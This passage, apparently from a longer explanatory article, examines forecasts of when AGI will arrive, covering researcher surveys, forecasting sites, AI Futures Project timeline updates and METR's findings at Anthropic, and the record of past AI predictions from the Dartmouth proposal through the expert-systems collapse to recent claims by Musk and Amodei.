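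For the latest survey, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, when they were more than 18 months old. The respondents had answered before GPT-5, the Mythos preview and the break-in at Hugging Face. The 2042 date for HLMI is therefore what researchers expected at the end of 2024, even if headlines present it as their current forecast.

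### Why do tasks and occupations get such different dates?

Respondents to these surveys gave far later dates for full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation, than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the 2022 survey, they gave FAOL an even chance of arriving by 2164. That date moved to 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the 2024 survey. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates was 69 years in 2023 and still 56 years in 2024.

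AI Impacts randomly assigns survey respondents to be asked either when machines could do every task or when they could do every occupation, which it calls full automation of labor (FAOL). With more than a thousand people in the survey, the two groups should be very similar, so the survey works as an experiment on wording, and the gap between their forecasts can't be a disagreement between optimists and pessimists. It is also strange that the forecasts for FAOL are later, since machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

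Sarma and colleagues suggest that FAOL comes later because machines must be deployed as well as capable. But the question is about when occupations could be automated, not when employers will automate them. Picturing particular jobs first may still lead respondents to think about deployment. Nobody knows which date respondents would keep if they saw both questions side by side. Adamczewski treats the answers to both questions as evidence about the same thing and combines them into one estimate.

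Changing the wording of the question moved the authors' date by more than 50 years, whereas AGI delegates and the most-cited authors were only ten years apart in 2013. The direction of change is more reliable than the dates, since both wordings produced earlier answers in each survey after 2022.

### Panels and forecasting sites

Sceptics often cite a 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. About 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is weak evidence of when they expect AGI, because a researcher may think AGI needs a new idea and also expect someone to have it in three years. Sutskever took roughly this position in his 2024 NeurIPS talk.

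Many researchers seem to think both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it will exist within five years. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4% thought it needed such a breakthrough. By Playtech's account, 19.4% expected AGI in three to five years, which brings the share who expected it within five years or thought it already existed to 66%. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the respondents must have held both views.

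The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is more cautious, with a conditional median of 2050. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

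Researchers at companies and universities also seem to differ. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, and others at universities such as Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample was small and not random, so the interviews can show that the divide exists but not how many years apart the two groups' expectations are.

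Forecasts on Metaculus have shifted more than experts' forecasts. In 2020 the median date for the first "general AI system" was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait had fallen to about five years by 2025, even for questions that require robotics. The same review also places the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s, so the exact year is uncertain. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so AGI questions probably attract people who find AGI plausible. Users can usually see the crowd's forecast too, which makes their answers less independent than replies to a private survey.

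### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts several times a year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their dates for an "automated coder", defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and Eli Lifland now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly earlier.

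Then, on November 10, the project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than his colleagues did, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would exist before 2028.

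The biggest reason was a METR report published five days earlier. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests. They wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months before, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

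Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate a date from the speed-up. Their existing model, restricted to futures that matched the new figure, gave a median of February 2027. The date became later when they also assumed a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. A simpler straight-line extension of the recent pace gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027, and extending reports of how much faster AI makes people work gave mid-2028.

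Several of the methods behind these dates depend on data from one company over a short period, so the dates are weaker confirmation of one another than they appear. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates would be too early. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors. They made their forecast partly by adjusting an earlier model, and they haven't settled on why that model was wrong, which is another reason for caution.

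Others who expect AGI soon are less sure. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. Mother Jones describes a community whose tone has become much more alarmed, though most people in it still think extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

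### Current figures

The table gives the most recent figures, some of which are nearly two years old.

| Who answered | When | What has to exist | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 conference authors | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Machines that could do every occupation | 50% by 2098 | Portfolio |
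| Metaculus users | 2025 | General AI, in some versions including robotics | In about five years | Sarma and colleagues |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 103 published AI researchers | October 2026 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 46.6% of respondents: already exists or within two years | Playtech |
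| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |

The 46.6% in the Cybernews poll is a share of people, not a probability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports a similar share from a smaller 2024 survey, in which 63% of AI researchers thought AGI would arrive within 20 years. If those researchers all thought it only slightly more likely than not, and the other 37% thought it nearly impossible, the average probability would be below 40%.

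The two most recent surveys of published researchers also disagree sharply. Two-thirds of Cybernews respondents expected AGI within five years or thought it already existed, while the conference authors gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 18 years. Cybernews used a definition that is far easier to meet and polled only 103 researchers, almost two years later. The results don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

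### Do the wrong people answer the surveys?

Of the people AI Impacts contacted, 15% took part in its 2023 survey and about 10% in its 2024 survey. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She cites an analysis in which the median response rate across 199 surveys was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers, about 50% larger than hers, had a 4% response rate.

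A low response rate matters only if people who answer have different views from people who don't. To make this less likely, AI Impacts pays respondents, sends many reminders and describes the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023 it also looked up details of people who hadn't answered. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only a tenth of the researchers contacted, so their lower participation can't have changed the results much. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia answered at 84% of the average rate. Respondents from this group expected HLMI sooner than others did, so a representative survey would probably have produced a slightly earlier date.

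Grace also checked whether people worried about AI had inflated the answers on extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried respondents didn't produce that result, but weaker evidence about timelines, because someone can expect AGI soon without worrying about it.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several researchers' objections to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions, some of which required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built. Not every researcher accepts that assumption. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without describing how it might happen.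 Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk from AI seriously.

These complaints are mostly about the questions on risk. Dietterich's refusal could also affect the dates, because he declined for much the same reason as Dreyfus a decade earlier. If people who reject the idea of HLMI tend not to answer, the average forecast will be too early. Grace knows of a few people who didn't respond because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might be about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts it is that many.

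Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected that junior researchers had responded in place of busy senior ones. Seniority doesn't seem to have made much difference in 2013, when the 100 most-cited authors gave the same median date as the ordinary members of the Greek association. But few people in either group answered, and the same may not hold now.

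A more serious gap is that the survey probably under-represents staff at frontier laboratories. If Field and colleagues are right that these researchers are less sceptical than academics, including more of them would make the survey's forecast date earlier. Whether that would make the forecast more accurate depends on why they are less sceptical.

### How much could selection explain?

A survey of AI researchers includes only people who chose to work on AI, even if everyone responds. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* tries to estimate how much this matters. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic are more likely to work on AGI, both groups will expect AGI sooner than equally well-informed people who chose other careers.

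AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public predictions made since 2000. For each one, AI Impacts worked out the first year in which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. The median was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The medians for AGI researchers and other AI researchers were 18 years apart, but the gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least 60 between the least optimistic.

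AI Impacts argues that selection probably explains at most the whole gap of roughly two decades. Wishful thinking and underestimating how long one's own projects take would also make AGI researchers' dates earlier. If either contributed, selection explains less than 18 years of the gap. Better information could also explain some of it.

But expertise might also make AGI researchers' dates later, because they may know about obstacles that outsiders overlook. The effect of selection could then be larger than the gap suggests, so two decades is a reasonable guess at its maximum but not a strict limit. The sample is also small, with 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers, who made their predictions over at least 12 years. When Müller and Bostrom asked AGI delegates and highly cited authors the same question at about the same time, the gap was only ten years.

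AI Impacts' estimate is hard to apply to current forecasts because it dates from a time when both groups expected to wait decades. A researcher who now expects AGI in 2028 can't have started from 2042 and moved her date 20 years earlier, since the two dates are only 14 years apart. Selection could still explain much of the difference between the groups, but nobody can correct an insider's forecast simply by adding two decades.

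### Do people closer to the work know more?

Insiders know some things that outsiders don't. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress hadn't changed much. METR also had data on models that the company used internally, and including the newest of these raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old rate. An outsider who reasoned perfectly from public results would therefore have underestimated Anthropic's pace.

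The METR investigation is also unusually useful for separating the effect of what people know from the effect of who chooses to join the field. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. Its members changed their estimate after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and selection can't explain a change in the same people. The Anthropic staff around them could still have influenced them. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, and its researchers belong to a small community. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, are two of the most alarmed people Mother Jones quotes, and they are married to each other.

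Readers can't fully check what changed the team's mind, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and might help competitors speed up their research. The redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Cotra, though alarmed herself, agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

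Mowshowitz found it odd that the report surprised so many people. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly for months that AI was speeding up their research, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times for its Opus 5.5 model. On this account, the groups differed partly in how much they believed the companies. Discounting a company's claims about its own product is sensible, but people who dismissed these claims entirely had to revise their forecasts all at once when METR supported them.

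Data from inside other laboratories suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam compared popular forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that the tasks AI could complete in real research were much shorter than benchmarks implied. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend had predicted.

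Naam thinks the benchmarks mislead because a computer usually has to score the answers. Test designers therefore choose tasks with a clear right answer, while much of a researcher's work is messier. The objection also applies to METR's finding about Anthropic, which is based on test scores. Models could improve twice as fast on such tests while their usefulness in open-ended research grew more slowly.

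People close to the work therefore don't all make the same forecast. Lifland and colleagues rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, while Naam uses little or none of it because Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic may be further ahead in automating its research, or the companies may be similar and only look different because they are measured differently. Comparable figures from all three companies on real research tasks would help show which explanation is right.

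## How have past waves of confidence and doubt turned out?

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and the target dates for many of their predictions passed long ago. The boldest predictions were wrong, often by decades. But later writers have sometimes exaggerated how confident the early researchers were, and skeptics have also made large mistakes.

### The Dartmouth meeting and the first forecasts

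McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave AI its name in a request for funding, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted ten men to spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College studying how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer.

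The Dartmouth proposal was more modest than the promise to solve AI in a summer that people often describe. The Rockefeller Foundation was more cautious still, and gave $7,500 of the $13,500 requested. Participants came and went during the summer of 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon arrived with the most impressive program there, which proved theorems in logic. Dr. Dobb's (2007), a programming magazine, joked that 51 years later researchers had at least solved checkers. It then conceded that, though "it took more than a summer", they had made significant advances on all the proposal's problems.

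McCarthy and colleagues also thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, not the speed or memory of computers. That view now looks incomplete at best, given how much language models have gained from scaling.

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, traced many famous predictions to their original sources. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the second prediction to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960.

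Muehlhauser thinks people read too much into Simon's twenty-year prediction. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough surroundings, unstructured problems or dealing with others face to face, because machines would have less of an advantage there. But this qualifies his forecast about jobs more than his forecast about machines, because people can keep a job that a machine could also do if the machine is more useful elsewhere. His prediction about what machines could do had not come true by 1980 or by 1985.

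The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful about uncertainty, but he also had to revise his forecast. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 guess.

One of the most quoted predictions of the period may have been invented. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied saying it. The article also claimed that a Stanford robot could travel around the moon for months by itself, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

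A 1972 survey suggests that the famous optimists weren't typical. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. By most accounts no such machine existed in 2022, so more than half had been too optimistic. The largest group, whom hardly anyone quotes, had correctly expected a longer wait.

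Some doubters also had good reasons. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the programming methods of the time couldn't produce human-like intelligence. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons, although AI researchers mostly ignored his critique. Claude Shannon, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer. In the computer he described, no single component had a simple job, which is broadly true of the neural networks behind today's AI.

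### The Lighthill report

In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field. He argued that researchers had delivered far less than they had promised. Their programs worked on small, artificial problems, but the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly on realistic ones. A program choosing among ten actions at each of 20 steps, for example, faces 10^20 possible sequences.

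The BBC filmed a debate about the report at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage, and McCarthy, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University and the psychologist Richard Gregory argued against him. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities on the basis of the report.

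Lighthill was right that general-purpose robots weren't close. SHRDLU, one of the most admired programs of the time, could move simulated blocks on a table and discuss them in convincing English. Its creator, Terry Winograd, later said he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even in its tiny world.

Many histories call the years after the report the first "AI winter", when money and interest dried up. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* disagrees, describing the 1970s as a time of steady growth for AI research. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a severe cut in Britain could coincide with growth in the United States. DARPA, the American military's research agency, also cut its AI funding around this time, but the AI researcher Nils Nilsson dates the start of the boom to about 1975.

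Researchers became much more careful about dates. In 1977 McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years.

### The 1984 panel

By the early 1980s, companies were excited about AI again and were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. Japan had announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which it promoted to Congress by promising military uses such as self-driving vehicles.

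In 1984, five speakers at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) discussed whether the boom could last. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is a transcript of the discussion. The moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, described "deep unease" among experienced researchers. In his worst case, DARPA's vehicles and Japan's project would fail within five years, every start-up would go under, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he didn't think it, or even a milder version, was very likely.

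Roger Schank, a researcher who also ran a software company, was the most pessimistic. When a former student asked whether doomsday was coming, Schank had said yes. Large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had little training in the subject, and he expected the companies' presidents to be disappointed and complain to senior officials at the Pentagon. He also admitted that when a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, he had answered that he could do it all in ten years, and he now thought he might not manage it in fifty.

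Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. John McDermott, who had built the best-known commercial expert system, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon AI and thought they would become better informed instead. When someone in the audience asked which other expert systems were successfully in use, he named several, but he didn't know how much companies used some of them or how much money they saved.

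Ohlander and John McDermott probably knew more than anyone else on the panel about military funding and commercial systems, and both were too optimistic. Their confidence fits MacKenzie's certainty trough. But Drew McDermott, who had no such stake in the panel's answer, also thought a collapse was unlikely.

Nothing at the conferences would have warned people. In 1986, two years after the panel, about 5,100 people attended the AAAI meeting, and 110 exhibitors filled 80,000 square feet, according to *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*. Buchanan (2005) recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that the expert-systems boom raised attendance for enough years to bring the association substantial income. High attendance was evidence that companies were spending money on AI, but it didn't show whether their projects were working.

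### The fall of expert systems

Companies built expert systems by having a "knowledge engineer" interview a specialist, write down candidate rules and test them on real cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules it had used and asked the specialist what to change. John McDermott's system, R1 (also called XCON), began with 480 rules for configuring computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. The company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

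By one estimate Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Then the market collapsed. Customers had bought software to replace scarce experts and found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989, DEC needed 59 technical staff to look after its systems, and few other companies could afford that. Relational databases, which universities and start-ups also developed around then, became standard business software because they stayed useful with less specialist help.

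DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards numerical supercomputers. The collapse only roughly matched Drew McDermott's worst case, although Communications of the ACM says it happened "just as described". DARPA's speech recognition work went well, its vehicle research later proved useful, and Japan ran its project for the planned decade instead of abandoning it at once. In South Korea, AI funding rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. But in the United States the slump outlasted the immediate losses. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, remembers continuing worry about a "winter" when she led the AAAI from 1993 to 1995.

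The collapse of expert systems is weaker evidence about AGI forecasts than people often assume. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products, and he knows of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Investors lost money because expert systems cost too much to maintain, which could have happened however far away AGI was.

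Researchers in this period were also too pessimistic about neural networks. A leading 1983 textbook spent only two sentences on networks that learn from a random starting point, dismissing them because no attempt had had "any degree of success". This was true of past attempts, but the author treated it as a reason not to discuss the idea further. The other major textbooks ignored such networks too. Researchers who kept working on neural networks often avoided the term "AI". In the 2010s their approach became the basis of the current boom.

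### Is AGI always twenty years away?

A popular joke is that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested that claim on 257 predictions gathered by researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

Armstrong converted each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the stated year if someone gave it a 50% probability, and the median expert's date for a collection of expert opinions. He didn't adjust the dates of people who had predicted slightly weaker or much stronger AI. He also had to judge whether phrases like "during this century" meant a range or a deadline.

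The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away. This accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 they labelled "non-expert" (39%). They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also rejected the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the speaker's expected life.

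Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, but people still repeat the original finding.

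Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them, this time looking at a slightly wider range of dates.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a lot, and AGI researchers again look more like futurists than like other AI researchers. Armstrong still found that every group except "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though he called the data incredibly sparse. The predictions also weren't independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in an edited version of the collection came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Those futurists may have been repeating each other's dates.

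Armstrong and Sotala also compared recent predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found that both sets tended to place AI a similar number of years away. They suspected that the newer predictions suffered from the same biases. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats such similarity as only weak evidence that forecasters ignore new information. It adds that when predictions span a century, many must be wrong, but the spread can still be informative.

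Another problem with judging forecasters by their failures is that, until AGI arrives, every predicted date that has passed was too early. Someone who predicted AGI for 2010 has already failed, while a prediction for 2200 can't be judged yet. Even a group with reasonable probabilities would therefore accumulate failures and no successes. The record shows that some people were overconfident, but it can't show that AGI is still far away.

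Some recent forecasts also depart from this pattern. Conference authors surveyed at the end of 2024 gave a date 18 years ahead, still within the usual range, but Dario Amodei and the AI Futures Project now expect transformative systems within a year or two. They could be wrong, but the dates they give fall well within their own careers.

### Recent claims

More recent predictions are easier to score because many are about narrower achievements or have deadlines only a few years away. The table includes people who expected too much and others who expected too little, with outcomes as of early December 2026.

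| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI will be vastly smarter than people in less than five years | July 2025 | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than the smartest person, probably in 2025 and within two years | April 2026 | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, disputed for Anthropic |
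| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code within 12 months | March 2026 | Did not happen |
| Conference authors, 2016 | Even chance of AI writing a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Early, by about 2023 |
| Conference authors, 2016 | Even chance of a robot folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Late |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | 8.6% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | End of 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
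| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of the same | End of 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Conference authors, 2023 | At least an even chance of AI building a payment-processing website | 2028 | Probably early |
| Researchers at NeurIPS 2025, according to TechRadar | Scaling up current models no longer brings meaningful returns | No date | Unsettled as worded |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | METR's longest 80% time horizon will be 3.4 hours (median forecast) | End of 2026 | Open, with 3 hours 6 minutes recorded in May |
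| Amodei, January 2026 | AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work in six to 12 months | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI will match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably exist in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | End of 2027 | Open |

Musk's claims are easy to check because he set such a high standard. Even the AI Futures Project still places AI that beats top experts at virtually everything in the future.

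Whether Amodei's forecast about code came true depends more on its wording. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and he didn't limit this to Anthropic. Nine months after the deadline, Anthropic said only that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code. If a company that builds coding AI was still below 90%, the industry as a whole almost certainly was too.

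The official at The Curve who gave the 90% figure for one frontier laboratory may have been counting throwaway scripts and other code that engineers never merge, so both numbers could be accurate. Someone could therefore argue that Amodei was right about a few companies. His longer-term forecast was only that we "may" reach a world where AI writes essentially all code, so strictly speaking it isn't wrong even if that doesn't happen.

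Scoring his forecast as simply right or wrong is also harsh on him. A forecast that people would keep writing most of Anthropic's code until 2035 would have been much further from the truth, but nobody would have marked it wrong yet because 2035 hasn't arrived.

Amodei's January claim about software engineers will be hard to judge for similar reasons. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying Anthropic "might" be six to 12 months from a model that "may" do everything engineers do. In January, some of the company's engineers had already stopped writing code themselves and were editing what Claude produced. But engineers also decide what to build, talk to customers and take responsibility when software fails. People who disagree about whether those tasks count could look at the same company in January 2027 and reach opposite conclusions about the claim.

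Researchers who had published at AI conferences made mistakes in both directions. In 2016 they expected AI to take longer to write good essays than it did. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could write them, and the company reported that the model had earned the top mark on an American history exam that includes essays. But the researchers expected robots to fold laundry sooner than the robots did. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment-processing website by 2028, and at least an even chance of fine-tuning a language model by then. AI's later progress in programming suggests that the website, at least, was possible well before 2028, though this is a judgement about the technology rather than a test result.

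The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also guessed too low on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The panel's median forecast for the best AI score on the hard problems was 14%, but the actual best was 33%.

The "scaling wall" is the least clear case. TechRadar's article on NeurIPS 2025 described the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a one-off and claimed that the gap between sounding smart and being smart wasn't closing. Several results from 2026 count against the idea that progress was ending, including the longer time horizons METR measured and its findings at Anthropic. But the claim that TechRadar attributed to researchers was about making models bigger with more data and computing power. Companies were also using reinforcement learning and AI-assisted research, so we can't tell from their progress how much they gained from size alone.

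### Why benchmarks don't settle the question

Someone could accept every benchmark result in the table and still doubt that AGI is close. Early AI researchers learned this from chess. Many of them thought that a machine able to play great chess would have the core of human intelligence, and that they could apply the same principles elsewhere. A machine did eventually play great chess, as they predicted, but their assumption about intelligence was wrong. Deep Blue relied on fast search and specialised chess knowledge, and it couldn't hold a conversation or run an office.

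Fortune warned in 1982 of a related mistake, the "first-step fallacy" of assuming that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical intelligent machine. SHRDLU's English, for example, was impressive because the program only had to discuss a few blocks, and researchers couldn't extend its methods to the rest of the world.

Today's language models are far more general than Deep Blue or SHRDLU, so the comparison isn't a strong argument against them. But high scores can mislead. Sarma and colleagues note that AI often reaches the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that test questions sometimes end up in training data. A model may then score well partly because it has seen the answers. Naam's objection that tests leave out work a computer can't easily mark also applies here.

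A poor score doesn't prove that AGI is far off, either. Companies might fix a specific weakness in months, or a model might be very useful despite it. People who expect AGI soon and people who doubt it both need to say in advance which results would change their minds, and why those results matter for AGI.

### Why a few results can't rank the forecasters

The table isn't a random sample, so it doesn't show that executives are overconfident or that academics are too cautious. Musk and Amodei are famous, so journalists remember their missed deadlines, while few people keep a list of executives' correct predictions. AI's surprising successes also get more attention than milestones that arrived roughly on time.

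Even a fair sample would have to be much larger to distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. Suppose two forecasters each make ten unrelated predictions, giving every event an 80% chance. One is well calibrated, so events she rates this way happen about 80% of the time. The other is overconfident, and his happen only 60% of the time. There is about a 22% chance that the overconfident forecaster gets at least as many right. With 100 predictions each, the chance falls to about one in a thousand.

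The specialists gave the Mathematical Olympiad result an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Their Brier scores were about 0.84 and 0.95 respectively, and lower is better, so the specialists did slightly better. But both groups had thought the event very unlikely, and events with an 8.6% chance happen about once in twelve times. This one result does little to change the overall finding that the two groups were about equally accurate.

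Counting predictions can also overstate the evidence, because several may fail for the same reason. One unexpectedly good model could beat forecasts about mathematics, programming and essay writing in the same month. A critic would count three failures, though all three might come from underestimating how quickly language models would improve.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that experts in a set of case studies were generally overconfident and concluded that models tend to do better than expert judgement. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier explained why experts might struggle. People usually become good at predicting when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone predicting when AGI will arrive may wait decades for an answer and will only get one. Practice on smaller questions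 may not help much if AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

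## Do expectations of AGI move investment?

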